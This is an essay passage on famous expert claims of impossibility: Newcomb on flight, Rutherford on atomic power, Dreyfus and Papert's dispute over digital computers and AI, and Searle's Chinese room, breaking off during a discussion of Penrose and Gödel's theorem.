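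The Wrights added an engine only after this. They calculated that they needed about 8 horsepower, and their mechanic, Charlie Taylor, built a petrol engine that gave about 12 and weighed around 80 kilograms. They treated the propeller as a rotating wing, so they could design it from their wind tunnel data. Newcomb had wished for a metal sheet twenty metres square and a millimetre thick that would be as stiff as a board. The Wrights instead stretched cloth over a wooden frame and stiffened it with wire bracing, like a bridge.

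On 17 December 1903, eight weeks after Newcomb's second essay, the Wright brothers made four flights near Kitty Hawk, North Carolina. The first lasted 12 seconds and covered 120 feet (37 metres). The last lasted 59 seconds and covered 852 feet (260 metres). The machine weighed about 340 kilograms with its pilot and had 47 square metres of wing. On the first flight it moved over the ground at only about 10 feet a second, but it was flying into a strong wind, so its airspeed was about 45 feet a second. That is far below Newcomb's few hundred feet a second, because the wings had five times the area of the plane in his example.

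Two hundred and sixty metres is not a long distance, so these flights did not refute the sentence in the book. The Wrights refuted it in October 1905, the year before the book came out, when they flew 39 kilometres in 39 minutes with an improved machine. Newcomb had probably not heard of the flight or did not believe the reports, which few people believed before the brothers' public demonstrations in 1908. By 1911 Harry Atwood had flown in stages from St. Louis to New York, and Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* quoted Newcomb's sentence to show how quickly aviation had advanced.

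The Wrights made discoveries about wings, propellers and control, but not of the kind Newcomb had allowed for. He was asking for an unknown substance or force, and he had said that "mere ingenious contrivances" with existing means would fail. The Wrights used existing means: spruce, muslin, steel wire and a petrol engine. Newcomb's essay mentions only steam and electricity as sources of power, though petrol engines were already well known. Alberto Santos-Dumont had won a prize in 1901 with a petrol-driven airship, according to Octave Chanute's survey of March 1904, on the website Today in Science History. Langley's engineer had even built a petrol engine with about four times the power of the Wrights' for only slightly more weight. Langley's machine still crashed, so he must have lacked something other than engine power.

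### Rutherford's arithmetic

Rutherford gave his opinion of atomic power on 11 September 1933, at a meeting of the British Association for the Advancement of Science in Leicester. The year before, John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had split lithium nuclei at his Cambridge laboratory by firing accelerated protons at them. Each split released far more energy than the proton had carried, and newspapers soon promised an end to manual labour.

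Rutherford objected that the newspapers counted only the protons that split a nucleus. According to the next day's report in The Times, reproduced in Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011), he said that "on the average we could not expect to obtain energy in this way". In a 1936 lecture, reported in *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986), he said that a lithium nucleus releases about 17 million electronvolts when it splits, but that only one proton in a hundred million splits one. That is an average of 0.17 electronvolts per proton. Cockcroft and Walton's protons had energies of up to 700,000 electronvolts, according to *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), the report of the meeting in the journal Nature. At that energy, the process releases about one four-millionth of the energy put in. To break even, one proton in 24 would have to split a nucleus.

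Ernest Lawrence, who was building accelerators in California, called this "purely a matter of marksmanship". But nobody can aim at a single nucleus, and a proton loses its energy to the electrons in the target long before it is likely to hit a nucleus. Rutherford was right about the process he described, but his argument does not apply to a gas as hot as the centre of the Sun, where a particle that misses one nucleus keeps enough energy, on average, to have a chance of reacting with another. It also does not apply where each reaction supplies the projectile for the next.

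### The chain reaction

The arithmetic assumes that every projectile has to be supplied with energy. Suppose instead that a neutron splits a nucleus, releasing more neutrons, and that on average k of these split other nuclei. One starting neutron then causes 1 + k + k² + … splits. If k is less than 1, the sum is 1/(1 − k), or 100 when k is 0.99. If k is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and the reaction continues until the fuel runs low or somebody stops it. The energy used to produce the first neutron then hardly matters. Neutrons work well for this because they have no electric charge, so nuclei do not repel them and electrons do not slow them down.

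The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, who had recently fled Germany for London, read about Rutherford's remark and disliked it. In *Anniversary*, Adams (2013) writes that Szilard thought of the chain reaction that same day, 12 September, at a street crossing. Badash and colleagues suggest that the idea came more slowly, and that Szilard first visited Rutherford's laboratory with a scheme in which helium nuclei would knock out protons and the protons would split lithium into more helium nuclei. This would be a chain reaction, but k would be minute because the particles are charged. Rutherford was annoyed, and Szilard later said he had been thrown out of the office. The visit may have turned Szilard's attention to neutrons.

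Szilard filed for a patent in 1934 without knowing of any element that would work. One candidate was beryllium, which can release two neutrons after absorbing one, but the reaction consumes energy. The same year, the Soviet physicist Lev Landau identified the missing piece as a reaction that neutrons start and that releases more neutrons. In the last days of 1938, Szilard gave up and asked the British Admiralty, which was keeping his patent secret, to withdraw it.

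That same month in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium in uranium that they had bombarded with neutrons. Barium is little more than half as heavy as uranium. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out over Christmas that the uranium nucleus had split in two and that each split, or fission, released about 200 million electronvolts. Szilard cabled the Admiralty to ignore his letter. In the spring of 1939, experiments in Paris and New York then showed that each fission also released 2 to 3.5 neutrons on average (the modern figure is about 2.5).

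Enrico Fermi's team then had to keep enough of those neutrons from escaping or being wasted. They stacked uranium among bricks of very pure graphite, which slows neutrons and makes them much more likely to split the rare isotope uranium-235. On 2 December 1942, at the University of Chicago, the pile reached a k of about 1.0006. It produced only half a watt, and no reactor generated electricity until 1951 (Europhysics News, 2011).

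Graphite, uranium and the neutron were all known in September 1933, but nobody knew that uranium nuclei could split. Rutherford ruled out a process. This was a much narrower claim than Newcomb's formula, which ruled out every combination of known substances and forces. If Rutherford had used that formula, the Chicago pile would have proved him wrong.

### What Rutherford meant

That reading depends on which report one trusts. Badash and colleagues quote Rutherford as dismissing atomic power "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge". The Hokitika Guardian (1933), a New Zealand newspaper, reports that in a broadcast that autumn he saw little prospect of power "by these processes". Both statements are clearly bounded. In the Times report, he begins with the bounded point about averages and ends by dismissing anyone who looked for power in the transformation of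 atoms, which sounds general. A cable in the Otago Daily Times' *Splitting of the Atom* (1933) includes only the general part, under the heading "A theory exploded". The physicist Edward Teller gave the strongest version, recalling in an interview for Web of Stories that Rutherford had said it would "never happen". Teller was speaking decades later and could not give the exact words, so his account is the weakest evidence of the five.

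According to Backreaction, the historian John Jenkin has proposed that Rutherford saw the possibility of a terrible weapon and deliberately played it down. Some evidence supports this. In 1916 Rutherford said publicly that he hoped nobody would learn to release atomic energy until people could live in peace, and around 1930 he told Maurice Hankey, a senior defence official, that nuclear experiments might one day matter to the country's defence. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* also describes him as afraid of an early release.

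Other evidence suggests that he wasn't trying to hide the route to atomic power. In a private letter, he told the chemist Arthur Smithells not to worry, because if atomic disintegration were feasible "it should have happened long ago on this ancient planet". He had no obvious reason to mislead an old friend. He is also unlikely to have been hiding the route because he pointed to it publicly in his 1936 lecture, saying that slow neutrons opened up new possibilities if someone could find a way to produce them in quantity using little energy. Badash and colleagues' explanation, that he was irritated with the newspapers, seems more likely, though his motives don't affect the arithmetic.

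The argument in the letter was weaker than the arithmetic. In 1939 Frisch used much the same reasoning to conclude that a chain reaction must be impossible, since uranium deposits existed. In 1972 French scientists found that uranium deposits at Oklo, in Gabon, had sustained chain reactions about two billion years ago.

### Failures of nerve and imagination

The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke used both men as examples in *Profiles of the Future* (1962), which opens with two chapters on why experts wrongly call things impossible. In a "failure of nerve", the expert has all the relevant facts but will not accept what they imply. In the terms used here, the result is a false bounded claim. In a "failure of imagination", the expert reasons correctly from the known facts but does not allow for a decisive fact that is still undiscovered. The bounded claim is then true, but the expert adds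 a false exhaustiveness premise to it.

Newcomb fits the first description well. Clarke put Rutherford under the second, but that is unfair because Rutherford spoke of "our present knowledge" and later named the particle that might change things. The American physicist Robert Millikan is a better example. He argued that the elements able to release energy by breaking up make up less than one per cent of all matter, and concluded that people were powerless to do any "titanic physical damage". His premise was roughly right, but one per cent is a great deal of material, and light nuclei can also release energy by fusing.

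Clarke's distinction is hard to apply in advance, since nobody can yet tell whether the decisive fact is still missing. He also offered the rule of thumb that a distinguished but elderly scientist who calls something impossible is very probably wrong. Stories like these cannot support that rule, because it is a claim about how often such scientists are wrong.

People remember wrong impossibility claims and forget correct ones. A successful flight proves a sceptic wrong on a particular day, but no such event confirms that a sceptic was right. Suppose experts have made 1,000 impossibility claims, of which 100 were wrong. If writers retell half of the wrong claims and one in 300 of the correct ones, their books will contain 50 wrong claims and 3 correct ones. A reader would conclude that experts are wrong 94% of the time, when the true figure is 10%.

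Newcomb and Rutherford both correctly rejected some ideas, but hardly anyone quotes those rejections. Newcomb called it futile to try to make a balloon by pumping the air out of a thin shell, because no known material could withstand the pressure. He also sided with the scientists who had doubted that explosives could bring rain to Texas. In the broadcast where he doubted atomic power, Rutherford also dismissed the popular fear that an experiment might blow up the universe. Retelling can also make their errors look worse. A 2003 collection of stupid sayings quotes Newcomb as calling flight "unpractical and insignificant, if not utterly impossible", but Today in Science History has found no original source for this much-quoted line.

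People forget failed hopes too. In 1900 the chemist Henry Carrington Bolton wondered whether discs of radium would soon light bicycles. Newcomb made the general point in 1901, when he wrote that "We have seen many wonders, therefore nothing is impossible" was not a sound inference. He was right about that, although he was later wrong about flight.

To measure how often such claims of impossibility fail, someone would have to collect them before the outcomes were known, for instance by taking every one that a journal printed in a given year and recording the goal and means each covered. Some would stay unresolved indefinitely. Newcomb's judgement on the airless balloon has held for more than a century, but it covered only known substances, so a new material could make such a balloon fly without proving him wrong.

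## Dreyfus on digital computers and Papert's reply

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (December 1965), Hubert Dreyfus, who taught philosophy at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), argued that digital computers were probably close to their limit, and that much of intelligence would have to await computers "of an entirely different sort". Like Rutherford's remark about atomic power, this claim left other means open. Seymour Papert, a mathematician who helped to run MIT's artificial intelligence (AI) laboratory, replied in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968) that Dreyfus had failed to establish even the limit he claimed.

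A digital computer works in separate steps on separate symbols, in practice zeros and ones. An analogue computer uses quantities that vary continuously, such as voltages. Dreyfus thought the brain was at least partly analogue.

### Early success, then trouble

The RAND Corporation, a research organisation in California, had hired Dreyfus to assess its work on AI. It released his report over the objections of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who led that work, as Brey (2001) recounts in *Hubert Dreyfus*. Simon had predicted in 1957 that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and prove an important new theorem. Dreyfus compared forecasts like these with the results in four fields. He repeatedly found that researchers succeeded quickly at easy tasks and then made little further progress.

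Arthur Samuel's checkers (draughts) program had beaten a former champion of Connecticut, but a chess program by Newell, Simon and their colleague J. C. Shaw lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old beginner in 1960. Their logic program had proved 38 of 52 theorems, yet Newell admitted in 1962 that he had not satisfactorily solved most of the problems of organising such programs. Five government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation without getting a program that translated well. Pattern-recognition programs could read hand-printed letters, but a programmer usually had to specify which features to look for.

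### Three human abilities and four kinds of activity

Dreyfus thought these fields had stalled because people process information in three ways that programs could not.

Dreyfus called one of them fringe consciousness, the ability to use information without attending to it. His example was a chess player who thought aloud for Newell and Simon. The player first noticed that an enemy rook was undefended, and only then worked through possible moves. Dreyfus doubted that the player had first run through all the pieces and their defenders, even unconsciously. He thought cues from the whole board had drawn the player's eye to the right area, which he called "zeroing in". In his view, programs could only do the move-by-move calculation that followed, which he called "counting out".

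Another was telling the essential from the accidental. Newell, Shaw and Simon had a program that planned a proof by ignoring minor changes to a formula. But before the program started, they had themselves sorted the twelve operations it was permitted to use into eight essential and four inessential ones. Dreyfus thought this sorting was the part that took insight.

The remaining ability, ambiguity tolerance, means making a meaning only as precise as the situation requires. "Stand near me" means one distance when a parent says it to a child in a crowd, and a very different one when one scientist says it to another at a bomb test. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had given a harder example. After reading that Little John was looking for his toy box and found it, readers know that the pen in "The box was in the pen" is a playpen, because a toy box does not fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel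 claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would let a computer work this out.

Dreyfus then divided intelligent activity into four areas, according to how far each depends on these abilities.

| Area | Examples | What Dreyfus expected of digital computers |
|---|---|---|
| Associationistic | memorising nonsense syllables, word-for-word translation | success |
| Simple formal | noughts and crosses, checkers, routine proofs in logic | success |
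| Complex formal | chess, Go, harder mathematics | success to a small extent |
| Non-formal | everyday language, riddles, recognising varied or distorted patterns | failure |

Dreyfus classes chess as complex because its rules are exact but nobody can examine every continuation. Non-formal activities have no complete set of rules. He argues that significant progress on both complex and non-formal activities would have to wait for a new kind of computer.

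### The alchemist and the man in the tree

The title comes from a comparison at the end of the report. Alchemists distilled quicksilver from what looked like dirt, and this success encouraged them to spend centuries trying to make gold. Dreyfus thought gold could be made from lead, and pointed out that people eventually did it after they gave up the alchemists' methods and worked on the nucleus.

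Dreyfus's other comparison is a joke about the word "progress", which the AI researchers Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman had defined as movement towards the ultimate goal. By that definition, he wrote, the first person to climb a tree had made "tangible progress" towards a flight to the moon. Climbing does bring a person closer to the moon, but no tree is tall enough to reach it. Here too people could reach the goal by other means, and unmanned spacecraft had already hit the moon by 1965.

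Dreyfus later called this kind of reasoning the "first step fallacy" and credited the idea to Bar-Hillel. The fallacy is to treat an early success as the first of a series of similar steps that ends at the goal. Bar-Hillel had seen this in machine translation, where researchers quickly solved many problems and thought that only a few remained, but those few were the hard ones.

The fallacy is real, but exposing it only removes a reason for optimism. By the same reasoning, early failure does not show that further progress is impossible. The two comparisons illustrate a limit but give no evidence that programming has one. There is independent evidence of a limit for alchemy, because chemical reactions supply far too little energy to change a nucleus. Dreyfus needed comparable evidence for computers.

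### Does the argument keep to its bound?

Dreyfus's claim was about digital computers only. In a 1967 essay that Papert quotes, he denied that he was arguing that "no computer could produce intelligent behavior". The brain processes information and is intelligent, so at least one intelligent information-processing device exists. The 1965 report limits its claim in the same way and ends by recommending research on machines that are not digital. A few sentences sound more general, such as one about information "inaccessible to a mechanical system", but in context they refer to digital computers, so he did not move from a bounded claim to an impossibility claim.

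Dreyfus's claim about the limits of digital computers conflicts with two things he accepted: that the brain obeys physics, and that a digital computer can solve the equations of physics. Together these imply that a digital computer with enough memory and time could simulate a brain and produce the same behaviour. He replied that this was useless in practice because nobody knew the equations for the brain, and solving them for even the simplest reaction would take far too long. That was a fair answer in 1965, but it makes the limit depend on current knowledge and available computing power, both of which can change.

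The concession also weakens the last part of the report, where Dreyfus tried to show that a limit exists in principle. He gave three arguments:

- Facts that might matter are endless. Someone betting on a horse race may need to know that a horse is allergic to goldenrod, or that the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner. A program cannot check every such possibility.
- A program that has to decide what is essential to a problem needs another program to guide that decision, which needs another, and so on without end.
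- The meaning of each word depends on the words around it. A program would have to settle all of them before it could settle any.

But a simulated brain would face the same races, problems and sentences, and would handle them as well as a real brain does. The three arguments therefore apply at most to programs that use explicit rules to process explicit facts, not to everything a digital computer might do.

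### Papert's charge

Papert's reply was an angry draft memo subtitled *A Budget of Fallacies*. He said that he was disputing Dreyfus's arguments, not his conclusions. His main charge was that Dreyfus would think of the most obvious algorithm for a task, see that it failed, and conclude that no algorithm could succeed.

One of Dreyfus's examples was searching a long list, which he assumed a computer would have to do one item at a time. For a telephone directory with a million names, that takes half a million steps on average. But the names are in alphabetical order, so a program can check the middle name, discard the half that cannot contain the name it is looking for, and repeat. This takes about 20 steps. Computer scientists had other methods for lists in no convenient order.

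Newell and Simon had openly reported technical problems with particular programs. Papert's second charge was that Dreyfus simply declared these problems to be "absolute obstacles for all possible programs". If so, Dreyfus inferred that no digital computer program could overcome them from the fact that no known program had.

Papert answered the argument about words and their context with a pair of equations:

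x + y = 101
x − y = 99

Adding the equations gives 2x = 200, so x is 100 and y is 1, although here, too, one might say that neither can be settled before the other. Programmers also routinely define things in terms of themselves. For example, the factorial of a number n is n times the factorial of n − 1, and the factorial of 0 is 1. This definition always reaches an end because each step leads to a smaller number. Mutual dependence is therefore no obstacle in principle. These examples do not explain how to interpret a sentence, and Papert agreed that ambiguity was a serious practical problem.

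Papert thought that Dreyfus's argument about horse racing relied on changing the goal. Dreyfus had written that a machine that leaves out relevant facts will sometimes do worse than an intelligent human. Papert replied that any other human will too. The argument works only if the standard is never to miss anything that matters, and nobody meets that standard. Papert called this the "superhuman human fallacy".

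One of Dreyfus's examples was already out of date. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make them look unequal. Dreyfus was sure that a machine scanning the figure point by point would register the lines as equal, but Papert reported that some existing programs erred in the same direction as people do.

Papert's memo isn't entirely fair to Dreyfus, who had admitted that nobody could set a limit on how closely clever programs might approximate human results, and that only experiments would tell. Repeated failure was also some evidence of difficulty, though weak evidence about all possible programs, because the efforts had been small and the machines feeble. Papert complained that Dreyfus never asked whether a computer with a million times the capacity would do better. He distinguished four barriers to building a mildly intelligent robot: things that no finite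 machine can do, gaps in current theory, lack of money and lack of skilled people. Only the first would support a claim about every digital computer, and Papert thought the main problems were the lack of money and people.

### Chess, checkers and a game against Dreyfus

Dreyfus had put checkers and chess in different areas, so Papert asked how they differed numerically. A typical position has about 7 legal moves in checkers and about 30 in chess. A program that looks n moves ahead, counting each player's moves separately, has about 7ⁿ sequences to consider in checkers and 30ⁿ in chess. For n = 6, that is about 118,000 sequences in checkers and 729 million in chess.

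The gap is large, but both numbers grow exponentially. Looking m moves ahead in chess takes as much work as looking n moves ahead in checkers when 30ᵐ = 7ⁿ, which gives m = n × log 7 / log 30, or about 0.57n. A machine that can look ten moves ahead in checkers can therefore look between five and six ahead in chess. This is a difference of degree rather than kind, and a faster machine or a better method can make up for it.

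Dreyfus also wrote that a checkers program can explore all possibilities up to twenty moves deep. But with seven choices at each move, there are 7²⁰ sequences, or about 80,000 million million, and a computer that examined a million a second would need some 2,500 years. Samuel's checkers program did not win by searching every possibility.

Dreyfus thought that chess programs had to either examine too many moves or discard some and risk losing the best one. Alpha-beta pruning, a method that programmers were already using, partly avoids this dilemma. Suppose a program has found a move that keeps the game level. It then considers a second move and finds a reply that wins the program's queen for nothing. It can reject the second move without examining the other 29 replies, because this reply already makes it worse than the first. If the program examines moves in the best possible order, a search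 six moves deep needs only about 54,000 sequences instead of 729 million, and gives the same result. The number of sequences still grows exponentially with depth, but the program can look up to twice as far ahead with the same amount of computation.

Papert said that anyone who tried to settle by philosophy what the best chess algorithms could do belonged with people who try to square the circle or build perpetual motion machines. The comparison is slightly unfair, because those people attempt things that proofs or physical laws rule out, whereas Dreyfus asserted a limit that nobody had proved.

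In 1967 Papert arranged for Dreyfus to play against Mac Hack VI, a chess program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT. Dreyfus lost badly. A computing newsletter printed the game with a phrase from his report, "no chess program can play even amateur chess". He protested that this was a statement of fact, not a prediction. Papert pointed out that "no program can" might mean either that none exists or that none is possible. The defeat did not refute the phrase as a statement about programs known in 1965. But such a statement implied nothing about future programs, and Dreyfus had been using such facts to argue that a boundary was near.

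Papert then asked whether Greenblatt's program counted as a "significant development". If it did, Dreyfus's forecast was wrong. If it did not count because it was not world champion, the forecast no longer ruled out machines with ordinary human ability, and researchers who hoped to build them were not deluding themselves.

### Deep Blue and AlphaGo

Dreyfus's loss to a chess program showed only that he was not a strong player. Much better evidence of how well computers could play came on 11 May 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. Hoekenga's *Mind over Machine* (2007) is about this match. Simon's prediction came true thirty years late. Many computer scientists were surprised too. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, McDermott (1997) recalls telling students the year before that computers would not challenge the best players for many years.

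Deep Blue examined up to about 200 million positions a second and scored them with a formula whose components its builders had chosen with advice from grandmasters. It was still counting out, at a speed that nobody had in 1965. Brey argues that the victory does not undermine Dreyfus's general position, because chess can be treated as a closed, formal problem, while medicine and economics cannot. That is reasonable for medicine and economics, but Dreyfus was wrong about chess, which he had named as one of the activities that needed a new kind of computer.

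Some commentators insisted that Deep Blue's search was nothing like Kasparov's thinking. The philosopher Daniel Dennett replied, in a passage that Boing Boing (2007) reprinted, that Kasparov's brain was, as far as anyone knew, also a "massively parallel search engine" with excellent ways of ignoring unpromising moves. Dreyfus had disputed this picture of the chess player, and the match could not settle the disagreement because it showed how well a machine could play without showing how people play.

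The board game Go was harder for computers. A typical position offers about 250 legal moves, and simply counting pieces doesn't show who is ahead. Programs without learned judgement remained well below the best professionals. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, four games to one.

AlphaGo used neural networks, which are long calculations, loosely modelled on nerve cells, with many adjustable numbers called weights. DeepMind's researchers showed one network some 30 million positions, in batches, from games between strong human players. After each batch, the training procedure adjusted the weights slightly to make the network better at predicting the human's next move. A version of this network then improved by playing against itself, and the researchers used those games to train another network to estimate who would win from a given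 position. During a match, AlphaGo used the first kind of network to select promising moves, searched ahead from them, and used the second to help judge the resulting positions.

Dreyfus's table of activities described how people play chess and Go as "global intuition and detailed counting out". AlphaGo, which ran on digital computers, fits that description quite well. Nobody wrote rules for what makes a move look promising, and its network responds to the pattern of the whole board. DeepMind's later program AlphaZero, which also ran on digital computers, learned chess entirely by playing against itself. It beat Stockfish, a leading conventional program, while examining about a thousandth as many positions per second.

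### What Dreyfus wrote about neural networks

*Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, a 1988 essay by Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, compares two traditions in AI. Researchers in one wrote programs with symbols that stood for things in the world and rules that stated how those things were related, while researchers in the other simulated networks of nerve cells and let them learn. The brothers thought the first tradition was failing because it assumed that every subject has a theory, a set of basic elements and principles that a programmer could write down. There might be no such theory of how liquids behave in everyday life, for example. A child may learn what to expect by playing with water for years, without needing a theory, and a network doesn't need one either.

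By then Dreyfus's target had changed from the digital computer itself, which he had excluded in 1965, to a style of programming. The brothers described how Frank Rosenblatt, who built early neural networks in the 1950s, wanted to construct a physical device "or to simulate such a device on a digital computer", and they did not object to the simulation.

Dreyfus and Dreyfus thought the networks might simply be getting "a deserved chance to fail". Their main worry was generalisation. A network has to apply what it learned from examples to new cases, but any set of examples fits many patterns, just as a number sequence in an intelligence test has more than one possible continuation. A designer can restrict the patterns the network can learn, but then part of the intelligence is the designer's. They suggested that a network might need the size and structure of a brain, along with human needs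 and a humanlike body, to share people's sense of which continuation is reasonable.

In 2001 Brey still thought events had largely proved Dreyfus right. No program could understand natural language well or answer open-ended questions about a text, and a network that generalised as people do would need millions of processing units, which was impractical at the time. Language models now routinely answer such questions and correctly interpret Bar-Hillel's sentence about the box and the pen. They are far larger than the networks Brey had in mind. They do not have bodies, though they learn from text written by people who do.

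### Written rules or arithmetic

Whether these successes refute Dreyfus depends on what counts as the operation he excluded. If it is the arithmetic that a digital computer performs, his claim covers everything such a machine can do. If it is the rules a programmer writes about the subject itself, such as what makes a chess piece safe or which traits identify a face, the claim covers only programs built from such rules.

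| Result | "No digital computer can do this" | "No program of written rules can do this" |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue wins at chess | false | false |
| AlphaGo wins at Go | false | unaffected |
| Language models interpret "The box was in the pen" | false | unaffected |

Dreyfus's report strongly supports the reading about arithmetic. He wrote that machines capable of non-formal activities "could not be digital computers", and he looked forward to "non-digital automata". Someone who followed this advice in 1965 would have given up on the hardware that later succeeded.

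Dreyfus's reasons support the other reading. Endless facts, endless planning programs and words whose meanings depend on each other are problems for someone who tries to write everything down. Dreyfus also observed that people usually learn non-formal skills from examples rather than rules, and networks learn from examples too. The most determined attempt to write common sense down, a project called CYC, began in 1984 and collected over a million statements such as "People normally wear underwear". According to Brey, by 2001 nobody expected it to solve machine translation. On this reading, Dreyfus was wrong about chess but identified a weakness in the AI of his day. He did not prove a limit, though. CYC was only one project, and a better set of written rules might do more.

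This reading also has to specify what makes a rule "written". A patient programmer could print out AlphaGo's weights and calculations and type them in again, and the resulting program would play exactly the same moves. A claim about what programs can do therefore can't depend on who typed them. It has to be about what people can formulate for themselves, or about what the symbols in the program stand for.

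Papert had seen the second possibility. He imagined a sealed computer that sorts cubes into two stacks. Observers try to state its criterion in terms of edges and faces but never quite succeed, even though the machine is following a program. The program's instructions move stored numbers around and do not refer to cubes. Papert joked that an observer who did not know what was inside might conclude that "computers cannot be simulated by programs".

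Dreyfus and Dreyfus drew much the same distinction twenty years later, between the zeros and ones of a Turing machine, which need no interpretation, and the symbols of traditional AI, which stand for things. They considered the objection that each unit in a trained network responds to some set of inputs, so one could name that set and say that the network applies rules about it. They replied that one more training example might change what the units respond to, so these invented features do not add up to a theory of the subject. This is a good reason to distinguish a network from a theory, but not to think that a digital computer cannot run the network.

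Dreyfus's mistake in the 1965 report was to draw a conclusion about digital hardware from arguments about explicit rules for chess, language and faces. That inference needs the premise that a machine whose basic steps follow exact rules can handle a subject only by following exact rules about that subject. This is an exhaustiveness premise on a smaller scale, and neural networks are counterexamples to it. His comparison with alchemy also fails, because physicists needed new apparatus to make gold, but AI researchers could change their methods without changing the kind of computer.

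Papert did not foresee those methods either. In the memo, he described two kinds of extremist: people who agreed with Dreyfus, and romantics who expected intelligence to emerge from randomly connected or self-organising machines. AlphaGo's networks began with random weights and acquired their skill through training, which is closer to what the romantics expected. But Papert also expected that a truly intelligent system would have to be very large, and the networks that learned to use language are very large.

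## Searle and Penrose on what a program cannot supply

Dreyfus accepted that a digital computer could in principle simulate a brain, which undermined his claim that some intelligent behaviour was beyond digital computers. Two later critics avoided this problem. The philosopher John Searle argued in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) that even a program that simulated a brain perfectly would not by itself produce understanding. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose argued in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) that no program could simulate a brain perfectly. Both said that some machines could think, although people often quote them as having argued that machines cannot.

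### The Chinese room

Searle argued against "strong AI", the view that a computer with the right program literally understands things, and that its program explains how people understand them. His example was a set of programs from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burnt and storms out without paying. Such a program could answer that the man did not eat the hamburger, although this isn't in the story, by using stored information about what usually happens in restaurants.

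Searle imagined doing the computer's job himself. He is locked in a room and knows no Chinese. People outside give him three batches of Chinese writing, with English rules for matching the symbols by shape and handing certain symbols back. Unknown to him, the batches are background information, a story and some questions, and the symbols he hands back are answers. Even if the rules and his skill at following them become so good that his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's, he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. A computer running the same program has nothing he lacks, so according to Searle it doesn't understand the stories either.

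The argument has three premises:

1. Programs are formal. They consist of operations on symbols that the machine identifies only by their shape.
2. Minds have content. The belief that it is raining is about rain, and people can express it in many languages with quite different symbols.
3. Form is not sufficient for content.

Searle argues that programs are formal, that minds have contents such as beliefs about things, and that manipulating formal symbols is not sufficient for having such contents. He concludes that running a program is not sufficient for having a mind. The first premise is close to a definition, and the second is hard to deny. The Chinese room is meant to support the third, because the whole program is running there and, in Searle's view, nothing understands Chinese.

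### The system, the robot and the simulated brain

Critics at Berkeley replied that the man is only part of a system that also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stored symbols, and that the system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise everything and do the calculations in his head. The system would then be entirely inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. If the critics insisted that some subsystem in him did, Searle asked what reason they had apart from the good answers, since his argument was meant to show that good answers are not enough. He added that his stomach also processes information under some description, though nobody thinks it understands anything.

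Searle is right that good answers don't prove that the system understands. But his inference from "the man does not understand" to "nothing in the man understands" is not valid either. A computer can run a program that imitates another kind of computer, which in turn runs a chess program. The imitating program contains nothing about chess, but the program running inside it plays chess. Similarly, the man can tell us only what he understands himself, not whether something else in him understands. The third premise therefore still rests on an intuition, although many people share it.

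The robot reply, from Yale, puts the computer inside a robot with a television camera and limbs, so that its symbols are connected to the things they stand for. Searle noted that this concedes part of his case, since it adds something to the program. He then imagined himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols now come from the camera, and some of those he hands back move the legs, but he doesn't know this and understands no more than before. This answer has the same weakness as his answer to the systems reply, because it concerns what the man knows rather than what the robot knows.

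Other critics, from Berkeley and MIT, proposed a program that simulates every nerve cell firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker. Searle replaced the computer with water pipes in which each connection corresponds to a synapse, a junction between nerve cells. The man looks up which valves to open, and the right answers come out. Searle said that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. He argued that the simulation copies the pattern of the firings but not the brain's power to cause mental states, just as a simulated rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet.

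Simulated rain gets nothing wet, but a simulated pocket calculator does add numbers. The main dispute is whether understanding is more like rain or more like addition. Searle thought even addition supported his view, because a computer that prints "4" doesn't know that the symbol means four.

### Understanding rather than performance

A machine can be judged against a goal of performance, such as answering questions about Chinese stories as well as a native speaker, or a goal of understanding, such as knowing what the stories mean. Searle's goal was understanding, and his thought experiment grants the performance, so his argument rules out no behaviour. Nobody can use it to predict that a program will fail at translation or at running a company, and a program that succeeds at these tasks doesn't refute it. Searle even agreed that if a robot behaved just like a person, people would find it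 irresistible to credit it with a mind, as long as they didn't know that a formal program accounted for its behaviour.

No test of performance can settle whether Searle was right. He thought that a machine would understand only if it had "causal powers" equal to the brain's, but he didn't identify them. He called it an empirical question whether Martians with a different chemistry might have these powers, and compared it with asking whether photosynthesis needs chlorophyll. Chemists can test for the sugar that photosynthesis produces, but Searle offered no comparable test for understanding.

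Near the end of the paper, Searle says that a machine could think, because people are machines that can think. He says an artificial machine could also think if its makers duplicated a human nervous system closely enough, and perhaps even if they used a different chemistry. He agrees that a digital computer could think if the term covers anything that one can correctly describe as running a program, since that includes people. He answers no only when he asks whether something could think "solely in virtue of being a computer with the right sort of program".

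The word "solely" makes this an operation-bounded claim. Some Berkeley critics had said that engineers would one day build devices with whatever causal processes the brain needs, and that these too would count as artificial intelligence. Searle objected only that they had dropped the thesis he was attacking. He went further when he said that certain materials, including stones and water pipes, were unfit to have a mind at all. That doesn't follow from the premises about form and content, though it may well be true.

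### Gödel's theorem

Penrose's argument starts from the first incompleteness theorem, which the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. The theorem concerns formal systems, which consist of axioms and rules precise enough for a computer to check any proof. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its denial. The theorem states that for any consistent formal system F that contains basic arithmetic, there is a sentence of arithmetic, G(F), that F cannot prove. Under a slightly stronger assumption, F can't disprove G(F) either, but Feferman points out in *Penrose's Gödelian argument* that the argument about minds needs only the fact that F cannot prove G(F).

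Gödel gave every formula and every proof a number, so that checking whether one number codes a proof of the formula with another number is routine arithmetic. G(F) is the statement:

No number codes a proof in F of the sentence with number g,

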